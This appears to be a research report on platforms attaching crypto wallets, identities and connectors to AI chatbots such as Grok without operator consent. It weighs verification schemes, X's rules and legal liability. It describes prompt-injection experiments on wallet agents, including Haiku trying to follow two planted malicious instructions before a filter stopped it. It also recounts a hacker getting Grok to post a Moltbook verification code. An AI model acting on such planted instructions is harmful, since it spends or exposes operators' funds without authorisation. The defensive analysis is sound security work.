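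Ghosh also let two Claude models, Opus and Haiku, operate a wallet. Each model did ten tasks, six of which contained a hidden instruction from an attacker. The models ignored or declined eight of the 12 attacks. Both proposed a deposit into a fake bridge, a service that claims to move tokens to another blockchain, and the guard blocked it. Haiku reported that it also tried to follow two other malicious instructions, but a safety filter in the surrounding software stopped it. Twelve attacks are too few to estimate a failure rate. The models also knew they were on a test network, which may have made them more careful.

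Even after an action, software can have trouble determining whether anyone authorized it. Hua and colleagues searched the records of AI agents for broken rules, such as payments above a cap or outside an approved list. Their software found a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. When they made the agents record approvals and other security details as separate data instead of leaving them in the conversation, that figure rose to 79.8%, while false alarms rose from 6.7% to 7.4%. Bankr's bot acted on a sentence in a public post, with no separate record that Grok's operator had approved the payment.

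None of these experiments covers a wallet that the operator doesn't know about. The researchers gave each agent a wallet and a payment tool, and developers can train a model to refuse strangers' requests to use such a tool. Grok didn't need a payment tool, because posting text was enough to trigger a payment. To test a wallet attached without the operator's knowledge, researchers would have to give it to a separate program that reads a chatbot's public posts, without telling the model or its operator. They could then measure how often ordinary translations and quotations trigger a payment, and how much the platform's checks reduce the losses.

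## Identities and integrations made in an AI's name, and how consent can be proved

A stranger can also use a chatbot's reply to open an account in its name. In early 2026 the hacker Jamieson O'Reilly got Grok to post a short code on X. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, accepted the post as proof of ownership and verified an account called Grok-1, which O'Reilly controlled. The account held no money, but readers had reason to believe its posts came from Grok.

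Grok-1 is the clearest case from 2025 or 2026 of an outside service giving a well-known AI account an identity its operator hadn't requested. For directories, software connectors and API keys, the evidence is mostly counts and demonstrations, and few documented incidents involve a named AI. Such incidents may be rare, or they may go unreported because a false listing leaves no one with a financial loss to report.

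### Grok-1 on Moltbook

Moltbook looks like Reddit, but only AI agents are supposed to post there. Matt Schlicht, who runs the company Octane AI, launched it in late January 2026, and Meta bought it that March. People show which agent is theirs by posting a code from Moltbook on their own social media account (Field, 2026, *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*).

To sign up for Moltbook, an agent sends the site a name and a description. Moltbook immediately returns an API key, a link for claiming the agent and a verification code such as "reef-X4B2". The owner then opens the link, confirms an email address, posts the code on X in a sentence like "I'm claiming my AI agent 'TomsGuideBot' on @moltbook", and gives Moltbook a link to the post. These steps come from a copy of the sign-up instructions on ClawHub, which has flagged the upload as suspicious, but Tom's Guide's *1.6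 million AI bots are on Moltbook* describes much the same process.

The API key therefore goes to whoever registers the name, before any verification. To get Grok-1 verified, O'Reilly needed Grok's account to post the code, and he got it to do so by talking to Grok on X. Gizmodo's *It Turns Out ‘Social Media for AI Agents’ Is a Security Nightmare* also reports this, but neither article gives the wording he used. Grok had little reason to refuse, since a few letters and digits don't look dangerous.

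A claim post works reasonably well for a person, because strangers can't normally dictate what a person posts. Moltbook designed the step to connect an agent to its human owner and assumed that a human ran the X account. O'Reilly used a chatbot's account in place of the owner's. The post proved that Grok's account had published the code, but not that xAI wanted a Moltbook account or knew about this one. The email step in the instructions wouldn't help much either, unless Moltbook required an address at the company's own domain.

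Unlike the attacker who emptied Grok's crypto wallet, O'Reilly held the account's key. "Now I have control over the Grok account on Moltbook," he told Field. He was demonstrating a flaw, and neither article reports that he misused the account. Someone less scrupulous could have used it to advertise a token. O'Reilly described a similar danger for Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI with an agent on the site, and warned that a correction "would never fully catch up" with a fake post. Fake posts from Grok would be especially believable because its real account had posted antisemitic messages six months earlier.

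Verification was also rare enough to impress people. By O'Reilly's count, about 16,000 of 1.5 million accounts (roughly 1%) had completed it in early February. By June the site listed about 207,000 verified agents out of 2.9 million, still only 7%.

Moltbook could easily have made the trick harder by accepting only posts that start a new thread, since Grok answers strangers in replies. This wouldn't protect a bot that writes its own posts and takes suggestions from users. Asking the owner to put the code in the account's profile would be safer, because a chatbot that can only write posts can't edit its profile. O'Reilly told Gizmodo that he assumed Moltbook hadn't fixed the flaw.

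### API keys and directory entries

Moltbook attributes anything done with an agent's API key to that agent. O'Reilly found every agent's key, along with the codes for claiming agents, in a database that anyone could read. According to Gizmodo, an attacker could have taken over any of the 1.47 million unverified accounts before their owners finished signing up.

Some keys may also have leaked through the agents' own posts. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found 572 strings formatted like API keys in nine days of Moltbook content. The study searched for patterns, so some of the strings may be fakes or examples. If a thief uses a real key, the service's records will show that the agent acted, and the operator will have to explain something the agent didn't do.

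Registering a name proves even less than holding a key. Nagli, a researcher whose work on Moltbook was reported by Fortune (2026), had his AI agent register a million accounts. He also said there was no way to tell whether an agent or a person had written a post. Tran (2026), in *Lessons from Moltbook*, argues that when identities are this easy to create, a few operators can make a claim look like the shared opinion of many independent agents. A verified Grok-1 account would be useful to such an operator, since a famous name may persuade more readers than many unknown ones.

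**ERC-8004** is an Ethereum specification for a public register that helps people and programs find AI agents. Each entry is an NFT that points to a file with the agent's name, a description and the web addresses where it offers services. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) counted 173,473 entries on three blockchains by 13 May 2026. Only 3% of the entries on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service.

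Platforms create many of these entries for agents they don't run. An account associated with one platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 entries and passed 6,909 on to different addresses. Xiong and colleagues don't establish whether the recipients had asked for them. Recipients don't have to request an entry, since it arrives like any other gifted NFT. Someone could register an agent called Grok and send the entry to Grok's wallet, which would make the listing look genuine to anyone who checked the owner.

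A false entry could also misdirect requests. A program looking for Grok might send a question, a confidential document or a payment to the server listed in the entry. The register's ratings would not prevent this, because they are cheap to manipulate. Xiong and colleagues found that manipulating a reputation on Base had a median cost of less than a third of a cent. They also judged that 90.6% of reviewers there showed signs of being fake accounts under common control.

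At least one website has assigned Grok a cryptographic identity. *Identity Claim* (2026) presents a key as the "verifiable identity anchor for Grok" and states that its purpose is to prevent impersonation. The site isn't at an xAI address, and it is unclear whether xAI was involved. If it wasn't, the page makes impersonation easier, because whoever holds the matching private key can sign messages that pass as Grok's. The site is obscure, and nobody seems to have been harmed by it.

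### Unofficial connectors

A connector lets an AI assistant use another product, such as a calendar or a code repository. Many connectors, known as MCP servers, follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, counted 21,643 of them in the protocol's official registry in August 2026. A connector may have access to its user's passwords and files, so it matters who wrote it.

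Unofficial connectors are often useful, and honest developers label them as unofficial, but users can't tell much from the name alone. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Li and Gao (2025) found 408 groups of software packages whose names differed only in an added part such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server". In 80.6% of the groups, different developers maintained the packages. Most of these developers may have just written tools for the same product, but a user who installs the wrong package gives a stranger the access meant for the product's maker.

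*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, describes a hypothetical attack that exploits this. The attacker registers a connector called "github-mcp-server", records every request and steals the tokens that give access to users' code. Fortune (2026) reported a real case in which people uploaded 14 fake add-ons to ClawHub within days. The add-ons posed as crypto trading tools and infected users' computers, and one reached the site's front page, but Fortune doesn't report that any of them used a particular AI's name.

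A connector can also cause actions to be attributed to the wrong party without anyone intending harm. Some connectors forward a user's access token to another service, which then records the connector's actions as the user's. Kraishan's scanner flagged this in 98 of 14,353 connectors. A manual check of a sample lowered the estimate to about 0.5%, or some 78 connectors. If the token belonged to a company's AI account, the company would be blamed for whatever the connector did with it.

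### Logging in and proving control of a domain

The simplest alternative to a claim post is to have the operator log in. The platform sends the operator to X, which asks whoever is logged in to approve the connection and then tells the platform which account approved it. O'Reilly's trick would have failed against a login, because Grok can't press an approval button by writing a reply. The login proves that someone with access to the account agreed to connect it. It doesn't identify that person, and the approval covers only what the screen described. Bankr creates a wallet without a login and asks for one when someone wants to control the wallet.

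The official MCP registry, which was still a preview version at the end of November 2026, can instead check control of a web domain. The steps in the Model Context Protocol documentation are:

1. The publisher creates a pair of cryptographic keys.
2. The publisher puts the public key in the domain's DNS records (the settings that tell computers where to find a site) or in a file at a fixed address on the website.
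3. The publisher's software signs a message with the private key, and the registry checks it against the public key.
4. The registry lets the publisher use names that begin with the reversed domain, such as com.example for example.com.

A stranger can't pass this check by talking to a chatbot on X, because the chatbot's posts don't change the company's website. Only someone with access to the domain x.ai could publish a connector whose name begins with "ai.x". But the publisher can choose the rest of the name. A developer with the GitHub username alice could list "io.github.alice/grok", and the registry would have verified only that the developer controls that account. To tell whether a connector comes from xAI, users have to read the whole name and know which domain belongs to xAI.

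The registry verifies control of the name in a listing but not of the remote server's address, according to Model Context Protocol guidance for connectors that run on a remote machine. The registry also relies on others to scan the code for malware.

A check can also go out of date. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 connectors and found that 370, or 4.2%, had kept the same name but moved to a different host. Most had probably changed their hosting company. But neither the registry nor a user can distinguish such a move from a takeover, and the protocol doesn't notify people who have already installed the connector. Kraishan recommends that the registry ask users to consent again when the host changes. Until it does, a user's software can store the original host and warn the user if it changes.

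### Wallet signatures and tokens issued by agreement

ERC-8004 has changed considerably since its first draft, so older guides to it can mislead. In August, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required each agent to have a web domain but left users to check that the domain matched the entry. One participant in the online discussion objected that anyone could still claim another party's domain on the blockchain. A later text on Ethereum's standards site let an entry advertise a payment wallet without proof that the wallet's owner had agreed.

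The version Xiong and colleagues studied in 2026 has stricter rules for wallets. When someone registers an agent, payments go to the registrant's own address. To name a different wallet, such as Grok's, the registrant must supply a signature from that wallet. The signature proves that whoever controls the wallet's key agreed to receive the agent's payments. The setting is cleared if the entry is transferred to a new owner.

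The stranger can still call the entry "Grok" and keep the payments, because the rule protects only wallets, not names. According to the wallet maker OneKey (2026), the newer specification lets the operator confirm that it controls the address in the entry by placing a file on its website. But this domain check is optional, so an entry without it is still valid.

*ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026), a companion standard, lists five kinds of verification for agents in the register, covering the agent's token, media content, blockchain code, web application and wallet. None of them covers whether the company named in an entry agreed to be listed.

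ERC-5484, an Ethereum standard from 2022, tells issuers to get a recipient's consent before creating a token. The issuer shows the recipient what the token contains and whether the issuer, the recipient, both or neither will be able to destroy it. The recipient signs, the issuer creates the token, and nobody can transfer it afterward. If Bankr's membership NFT had worked this way, the person who gave one to Grok's wallet would have needed a signature from that wallet. However, the standard's required functions don't include one that checks the signature, so a careless issuer could skip getting it.

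How much either kind of signature proves also depends on who can make the wallet sign. If the service behind a server-held wallet accepts requests from a chatbot's public posts, a stranger could get the chatbot to request a signature, just as O'Reilly got Grok to post a code. The signature would be valid, but it would be no better evidence of what xAI wanted than the claim post was. A service that creates wallets for other people's accounts should therefore not sign any consent for an account's owner until the owner has claimed the wallet.

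### Signed requests from bots

Websites have a related problem because any program that visits can identify itself as a well-known AI. Under Web Bot Auth, a proposal for signed bot identities, the operator publishes a public key on its domain and the bot signs its requests with the matching private key. The website looks up the public key and uses it to check the signature. An impostor that copies the bot's name can't produce a valid signature without the private key.

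Base's *ERC-8004 Agent Registry* describes a similar method called ERC-8128, in which an agent signs each web request with its Ethereum key. The request includes a digest, a short code computed from its contents, so the website can detect changes made in transit. An ERC-8128 signature leads back to a blockchain address instead of the domain used in Web Bot Auth, and the address alone doesn't show which company is behind the agent.

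A service like Moltbook could use such signatures to reject posts made in Grok's name that xAI hadn't signed. O'Reilly's API key would then have been useless for posting as Grok. Each request would need its own signature, whereas a single claim post authenticates every later action on the account.

The signature still doesn't show whose idea the request was. Suppose an AI agent can fill in web forms for its users, and a stranger tells it to open an account on a website. The agent's software signs the request, and the website correctly verifies that the agent sent it. If the website also treats the signature as proof that the agent's operator wants an account, it makes the same mistake Bankr's bot made with Grok's posts. The operator could avoid this by signing its own decisions with a separate key and keeping that key away from any software that takes instructions from the public.

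### Control of an account and authority to bind a company

All of these checks establish control of an account, domain or wallet, but not the authority to commit the company that owns it. A hobbyist who runs a bot from a personal account has both, so a login is good enough. At a company the size of xAI, most of the people who can pass a check don't decide whether the company should have a crypto wallet.

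| Check | Who can usually complete it | Could a stranger complete it through the chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| Login to the account | Social media staff, or an agency that works for them | No |
| Claim post | Anyone who can get the account to post | Yes, as O'Reilly did |
| Control of a domain | Staff who manage the website or its DNS records | No |
| Signature from a wallet | Whoever can get the wallet to sign, including a service that holds its key | Yes, if posts can trigger signatures |
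| Token issued under ERC-5484 | The same as for a wallet signature | Yes, if posts can trigger signatures |
| Signed web request | Software with access to the bot's key | Yes, if the bot sends requests for strangers |

The MCP registry used to let any member of a GitHub organization publish connectors under the organization's name. It now requires the publisher to be one of the organization's owners, so ordinary members can no longer publish or overwrite connectors in its name. A GitHub owner can't necessarily sign contracts for the organization, but companies make far fewer people owners than members.

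To verify authority, a platform needs a statement from the company about the specific link. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should go beyond a name or wallet address and connect the agent to its operator, service address, software version, permitted tasks and authority over a wallet. A record of consent could include most of these items. For Grok's wallet, it might state that xAI accepts a wallet on Bankr for receiving fees, that posts must not trigger payments, and that the permission ends after a year. xAI could publish the statement on its own website, where a stranger can't get the chatbot to write it, and withdraw it by taking it down.

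This would take a company some effort for each platform, and most would never bother for a service they didn't ask to join. That is acceptable if the platform treats a missing statement as a refusal. *MCP-38* recommends that registries reserve popular names or verify whoever wants to use them. A directory that followed this advice would keep the name "Grok" out of use until xAI asked for it, which would protect xAI without any action on its part. The directory would have to decide which names are famous enough to reserve, and unofficial tools would need names that make their status clear, such as "alice's connector for Grok".

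## Platform rules and legal responsibility

X's rules come closest to letting an account operator refuse an attached wallet, token or identity, although X wrote them for spam and privacy. Bankr, Bags and pump.fun explain how a named person can collect money but publish little about how to refuse it.

### X's rules for developers

Bankr reads and answers posts through X's API, so it must follow X's rules. X's *Automation rules* (2026), updated in April, allow an app to reply automatically only to someone who has asked for a reply or clearly shown that they want one. The app may send one reply per interaction and must offer an easy way to opt out. A bot that writes its replies with AI also needs X's written approval in advance.

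X now enforces part of this in software. Cubbins (2026) reports that since 23 February 2026, an app on most of X's plans can reply through the API only if the author of the post has mentioned or quoted the app's account. The change came ten weeks before the theft from Grok's wallet but didn't hinder the attacker, because Grok's reply tagged Bankr's bot. The rule also restricts only posting, so Bankr could still have read Grok's reply and sent the tokens without announcing the transfer.

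The written rule is stricter because a mention must suggest that the user clearly wants a response. When a chatbot tags a bot at a stranger's request, the tag doesn't show what the chatbot's operator wants.

X's automation rules also require consent before an app acts automatically through a user's account. Logging in to the app through X isn't enough. The app must describe the actions, get express consent and stop as soon as the user opts out. If its purpose changes substantially, it must ask again. But the rule covers actions taken through the X account itself, such as posting or following, whereas Bankr reads Grok's posts and moves tokens on a blockchain without posting as Grok.

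X's *Developer Policy* is broader. It requires express and informed consent from each person using a service before the developer takes "any action on their behalf", which could include a payment. Bankr could answer that xAI doesn't use its service, but Bankr also says that xAI's account controls one of its wallets, which would weaken that answer.

The policy's rule on "off-X matching" comes closest to covering name-keyed wallets. A developer needs a person's express opt-in consent to link their handle or user ID to an identifier outside X, such as a device or household. A wallet address is plausibly such an identifier. The rule exempts public data, including handles and posts, if people would reasonably expect the developer to use it that way. This exception probably wouldn't help Bankr much, because few people would expect a developer to assign them a wallet based on their handle, and it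 seems meant for companies matching records they already hold. However, the rule protects "a person", and X may not have had chatbots in mind.

X's deletion rule may be the most useful one for an operator. Under X's guide for developers, they must delete X content from their systems within 24 hours if a user asks. X counts a user ID as content, and in Privy's sample code the saved ID is the only link between an account and its wallet, so deleting the ID would unlink them. This is an inference from a rule aimed mainly at stored posts, and the *Developer Policy* limits the duty to content that has changed or disappeared on X. Deletion would also strand any tokens in the wallet, and a bot built like the sample would create a new wallet the next time the account mentioned the bot.

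An operator can also block Bankr's bot on X. X requires developers to respect blocks and forbids them from using someone else's login to get around them. But X has let blocked accounts see public posts since late 2024, so it is unclear whether a block would require Bankr's software to stop reading Grok's posts.

All these rules are part of X's contract with developers. X can suspend a developer who breaks them, but an account operator can only complain. xAI was unusually well placed to complain because X belonged to the same corporate group. Reports on the theft don't mention any action by X against Bankr.

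### Privy's contract with Bankr, and xAI's own terms

Privy's *Developer terms of service* (2025), dated 16 December, make developers responsible for the notices and consents that a server-held wallet requires. If someone other than the user has ultimate control of the wallet, the developer must explain exactly how it works and who can sign for it. The terms are newer than Grok's wallet, so they apply only to how Bankr ran it in the months before the theft, and only if Privy still supplied the technology then.

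These terms define a "user" as one of the developer's end users and bar the developer from using Privy's service for the benefit of any other third party. Bankr therefore had to inform xAI and get its consent if xAI was a user, and arguably had no permission to run a wallet for it otherwise. Privy could enforce either rule but has little reason to, because it advertised Grok's wallet as a success in March 2025 and the terms require developers to cover Privy's losses from any claim over a server-held wallet.

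The terms also cast doubt on Bankr's statement that it did not have custody of Grok's wallet or hold its keys. Privy describes every wallet as in the custody of either the user or the developer, and keeps at most part of a key itself. xAI hadn't set anything up, which leaves Bankr as the only candidate. Privy also warns developers that a server-held wallet may not count as self-custodial with respect to them. A court could therefore treat Bankr as the wallet's custodian.

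Bankr requires new customers who log in by email to accept its terms of service. Privy's description of the route through X has no such step. xAI likely never agreed to Bankr's terms, so Bankr probably couldn't rely on any liability limits in them.

xAI's contracts don't reach Bankr either. SpaceXSI's enterprise terms forbid customers from letting third parties use its services except as the agreement allows. A developer who builds a bot on Grok's model and connects it to a wallet has to answer to SpaceXSI under that contract. An outside platform that attaches a wallet to the bot hasn't signed anything. The consumer terms exclude Grok on X altogether.

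### Collecting money and refusing it

According to Solana Compass, a person whose work or name inspired a token on Bags can verify a social media account and claim the token's royalties. Bags' *Get Fee Share Wallet V2* lookup, which matches a username to a wallet, has no field for the recipient's consent.

The index of Bags' technical documentation lists no page on opting out, but it does list a command that lets a token's fee administrator change who receives the fees. A recipient who wants to be removed can ask the administrator, who may be the stranger who added them.

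Fees assigned to an AI agent can also end up with the wrong person. According to a third-party copy of Bags' instructions, an agent logs in to collect fees by publishing a verification message on Moltbook. If a token's fees had been assigned to Grok-1, the Moltbook account that O'Reilly controlled, he, not xAI, could have collected them. According to Bags' newer documentation, agents sign in with a wallet signature, which makes this harder.

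CoinMarketCap's *Pump.fun Overhauls Creator Fees Amid Launch Spike* also reports that recipients on pump.fun can claim fees at any time. Someone who refuses the fees can therefore still be pressed to claim them. BeInCrypto reports that Steinberger, who had refused all such fees, described persistent messages urging him to claim them.

Pump.fun has a complaint procedure for trademarks. Under Doji's *Trademark Guidelines*, pump.fun removes content from its website if it decides, in its "sole discretion", that the content violates someone's rights.

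The table separates options that a written rule supports from those that depend on someone's goodwill.

| What the operator can do | Basis | What remains afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Tell Bankr's bot to stop replying | Right to opt out under X's rules | The wallet and payments from it |
| Ask Bankr to delete the account's X data | X's developer guide, if it covers the link to a wallet | The tokens, without an account attached |
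| Turn off orders from X replies | Bankr's settings, after logging in | The wallet and incoming fees |
| Ask Bankr to ignore the account's posts | Favor from Bankr | The wallet and incoming fees |
| Ask to leave a token's fee list on Bags | Favor from the token's fee administrator | The token |
| Report a misused trademark to pump.fun | Complaint, decided by pump.fun | The token and its fee settings |

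Bankr's block on Grok is the clearest example of a protection that a platform provides voluntarily. Bankr had already dropped the block once, and no published rule requires it to keep the stricter version that BeInCrypto reported after the theft. None of the options lets an operator refuse a wallet before it is created.

### Who owns an unsolicited gift

No known court ruling deals with a wallet that a platform created for an AI account without a request, so how general law applies to Grok's wallet has to be inferred. A leading English case on gifts is *Standing v Bowring* (1885), in which a widow transferred £6,000 of government bonds into the joint names of herself and her godson without telling him. When she later wanted them back, the Court of Appeal ruled against her because the godson had become a joint owner as soon as the transfer went through, although he could refuse the gift once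 he learned of it. American law reaches a similar result. It requires the recipient to accept a gift but presumes acceptance if the gift is beneficial.

Grok isn't a legal person and can't own property, so a gift of tokens to "Grok" either went to xAI, the company behind the account, or failed. If it went to xAI, the company may have owned the tokens before anyone there had heard of them. This reading fits Bankr's view that whoever controls the account controls the wallet.

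The argument that the tokens were a gift to xAI is weakest on delivery. The godson was named in the official register of bondholders, whereas xAI wasn't named in any record, and Bankr's software could spend the tokens without xAI's approval. A court could decide that a gift isn't complete while an outsider keeps that power. Even so, xAI would have a better claim than Bankr, which doesn't say it owned the tokens.

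The trading fees are harder to treat as gifts, because the traders were paying for trades and didn't mean to give xAI anything. If xAI refused a gift, the giver would normally keep it, but returning these fees would mean tracing small amounts to a great many traders.

The Uniform Disclaimer of Property Interests Act, a model law that a number of US states have adopted, sets out how to refuse property. A person must refuse in a signed record that describes the property, and can't refuse it after accepting it. Selling the tokens would count as acceptance, but xAI logging in to Bankr only to see what was there probably wouldn't.

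A valid disclaimer is also irrevocable. The developer Huntley publicly turned down the $RALPH money but later collected it, so the platform evidently didn't treat his refusal as final. Steinberger's announcement that he wouldn't accept token fees, which MEXC also reported, may not meet the model law's formal requirements either. But it would make it hard to argue that he had accepted them, and a similar statement from xAI would do the same for Grok's wallet.

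### Whether a bot's post can bind its operator

Bankr treated Grok's reply as a payment order from the wallet's owner. Apparent authority would require Bankr's belief to rest on something xAI itself had said or done.

Bankr has some evidence for such a belief. xAI had used Grok's account for a company statement in July 2025, so its posts sometimes represented the company. X also tells its users, "You are ultimately responsible for the actions taken with your account." But that is a condition of using X, not a statement to wallet services that a chatbot may spend money. Bankr also had strong reasons for doubt, because it had blocked Grok after the first theft. The attacker couldn't rely on apparent authority, because he knew where the order had come from.

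In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the best-known ruling on a chatbot's words, a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which applies only if the company owes the listener a duty of care. Air Canada owed its passenger that duty, but Bankr wasn't xAI's customer in any comparable sense.

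xAI's silence creates more risk for it than the reply does. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, describes a form of estoppel, a rule that can make people answer for a false belief they allowed to stand. A company may be liable if it knows that others believe a transaction is on its account, knows that they may act on that belief and takes no reasonable steps to correct it. xAI probably knew from mid-March 2025 that people regarded the wallet as Grok's. Someone who lost money after dealing with the wallet on that basis could try this argument. They would have to show that the belief was justified and that it caused the loss. Most DRB buyers would struggle with that, since they were trading with each other.

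xAI could also take on responsibility by ratification, meaning that a principal approves an act after the event. If it learned how Bankr had run the wallet and then kept the proceeds, Bankr could argue that xAI had approved the arrangement. A company that wants to secure the money without approving what came before should therefore put that in writing when it logs in.

If the order didn't bind xAI, the transfer was unauthorized, and xAI might have a claim against the attacker or Bankr for the roughly $35,000 still missing. To sue, xAI would have to argue that it owned the wallet, and the amount is hardly large enough to justify that.

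### Whether using the AI's name implies endorsement

Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the US trademark statute, prohibits using a name in a way likely to confuse people about whether its owner is affiliated with a product or has approved it. The owner doesn't need a registered trademark. The law does allow nominative fair use, in which someone uses a name to refer to its actual owner, uses no more of the brand than necessary and doesn't suggest sponsorship.

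A database entry that matches Grok's account to a wallet is unlikely to confuse anyone, because the public never sees it. Advertising is riskier, and both Base and Bankr's founder had used Grok's earnings for publicity. They could reply that the wallet and the earnings were real. xAI would answer that customers might assume it was working with Bankr. That argument is reasonable, but Grok's posts about DRB from xAI's official account weaken it. Going more than a year without objecting publicly wouldn't help xAI either.

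A launchpad can also mislead buyers by showing a famous account as a fee recipient. Even if the listing is accurate, buyers may think the account's owner is involved. X's *Developer Policy* prohibits names that falsely imply an affiliation with third parties. Doji tells pump.fun's users to get explicit permission before publishing anything that suggests a trademark owner endorses them. It allows fan tokens and parodies if the title makes clear that they have no connection to the trademark owner.

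Pump.fun asks for a registration or application number on its complaint form, so the owner of an unregistered name may have trouble using the form even with a good claim under the Lanham Act. A successful complaint removes the content from pump.fun's website but not from the blockchain, so other sites can keep showing the token. On Bankr, a token's creator can't change its image or description after launch, so even a cooperative creator couldn't remove a misleading reference to Grok.

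### Responsibility for an added capability in EU law

The AI Incident Database lists xAI among the alleged developers of the systems involved in the theft, but this is an editorial classification with no legal effect. Two EU laws address what happens when an outsider changes someone else's product.

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company becomes the legal provider of an AI system that another company built if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Most of the provider's duties then move to that company. The original provider must still cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

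Article 25 almost certainly doesn't apply to Grok's wallet, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, but not trading or sending crypto. The principle still suits the case, since Bankr turned Grok's posts into payment orders. But it is debatable whether Bankr changed Grok's purpose, because Bankr didn't change the chatbot itself and instead built a separate program that reads its posts.

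The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, whether or not it is a high-risk system, and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects even if they weren't careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law. The theft of May 2026 happened too early to be covered.

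In a similar case after that date, the first issue would be whether the outside platform had made a "substantial modification". Unless product safety rules set another threshold, this means a change to a product's original performance, purpose or type that the manufacturer didn't foresee in its initial risk assessment, and that creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Anyone who makes such a change outside the manufacturer's control, and then puts the product on the market or into service, counts as a manufacturer too. The ability to move money is a new hazard for a chatbot, but a court could still decide that the case involves two interacting products and that neither was modified.

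A third party's integration is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorizes or consents to it. According to the directive's introductory text, a manufacturer doesn't consent merely by failing to prohibit an integration, so xAI's silence about Bankr would not count as consent. Lack of consent isn't a complete defense, because courts assessing a product must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it. If a provider's chatbot has already lost money twice through the same bot, the provider would find it hard to argue that a third loss was unforeseeable.

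The directive's narrow definition of damage would defeat most claims anyway. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, not for purely economic losses. A company in xAI's position couldn't use the directive, and neither could DRB holders whose tokens had fallen in price. Stolen tokens still exist in the thief's wallet, so even an individual owner would have trouble arguing that the tokens were damaged. Claims over emptied wallets will mostly depend on contracts and on each country's ordinary law of negligence and property.

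### Sanctions and taxes on unrequested assets

In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes crypto from many people to hide where it came from. Someone then used it to send small amounts of ether to the public addresses of celebrities, a practice called dusting. This gave the recipients legal duties even though they had done nothing, because Americans who come to hold a sanctioned party's property must freeze it, report it to the Treasury within ten business days and file a further report each year.

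The Treasury's sanctions office published guidance that September confirming that the rules technically applied to dusting. The office said it wouldn't prioritize enforcement over late reports if the transfers had no other link to sanctions.

The guidance no longer applies to new transfers from Tornado Cash. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning the service's unchangeable software. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on 21 March 2025, two weeks after Grok's first token. The reporting duties still apply to property of anyone who remains under sanctions.

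If such a person sent tokens to Grok's wallet, the duty to freeze them would probably fall on Bankr first, because its software could stop the wallet from paying out. xAI could argue that it had never possessed the tokens, but claiming the wallet would make that argument much weaker. The leniency of 2022 might not help either company, because it concerned nominal amounts and Grok's wallet had collected close to $1 million in fees.

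Taxes raise a similar issue. The IRS ruled in 2019 that people who receive tokens after a blockchain splits have income once they can transfer or sell them. A ledger entry alone isn't enough. xAI could argue that it couldn't transfer or sell the tokens in Grok's wallet before logging in. The IRS could reply that logging in was all Bankr required.

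## Whether model providers should be able to refuse

X's rules give an account operator grounds to complain about an attached wallet, but no way to prevent one. Whether an operator should be able to refuse one depends partly on what a refusal would involve, because a platform can't deliver everything an operator might want.

### Forms of refusal

A rule could require the platform to get the operator's consent before creating a wallet, or only to remove the wallet on request (an opt-out). The platform could also keep the wallet but ignore commands from the account. The operator could publicly disclaim the wallet without the platform's help. Closing a wallet that already holds money is the most complicated option.

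A platform such as Bankr controls its own software and records, so it decides whether an account gets an address, whether a post counts as an order and, in practice, whether a payment gets signed. Because it doesn't control the blockchain, it can't stop strangers from sending tokens to any existing address or using another service to create a token called Grok.

Prior consent is the only one of these measures that keeps money from building up, because without a wallet there is no address to pay. Someone could still generate an address and call it Grok's, but Grok's posts couldn't trigger payments from it. Prior consent also protects an operator that has never heard of the platform.

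An opt-out helps only operators that have found out about the wallet. For it to last, the platform has to keep the account's ID on a list of refusals, as email marketers do for people who have unsubscribed. Otherwise, the platform would create a new wallet the next time the chatbot mentions the platform's bot. An operator would have to repeat the request on every platform unless platforms agreed to check one notice on the operator's website. Website owners already use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, although crawlers can ignore it.

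A block on commands stops a chatbot's posts from spending the money, but fees keep arriving, so the amount at risk if the block fails grows over time. A rewrite removed Bankr's first block on Grok while the wallet still held a large balance.

A disclaimer changes what buyers believe but not how a token's software works. OpenAI tried one in July 2025, after the brokerage Robinhood began giving European customers "OpenAI tokens". OpenAI, whose shares didn't trade on any exchange, wrote on X that the tokens were not equity and that it had neither partnered with Robinhood nor endorsed them. Robinhood replied that the tokens gave customers indirect exposure to OpenAI through Robinhood's stake in a company set up to hold the investment. The Bank of Lithuania, Robinhood's main regulator in the EU, asked for clarification, and Robinhood's chief executive kept defending the tokens. OpenAI's statement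 was worth making because it warned buyers within days, but it could not cancel the tokens. OpenAI could at least point out that transfers of its shares need its approval, while xAI has no comparable say over who receives a token's fees.

To close a wallet cleanly, a platform has to take several steps in order:

1. Switch off payments triggered by posts.
2. Redirect future fees, where the launchpad allows it.
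3. Move out whatever the wallet holds.
4. Delete the link between the account and the address, and add the account to the list of refusals.

If the platform destroyed the key before redirecting the fees, later payments would collect at an address from which nobody could withdraw them. Even if the wallet were closed properly, strangers could keep sending tokens to it, but a chatbot's posts would no longer trigger transfers out of it.

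### Blame for something the operator didn't choose

The argument for a right to refuse is that people who get blamed for a risk should be able to decline it, that a platform can easily ask them first, and that silence from someone who was never told is not consent.

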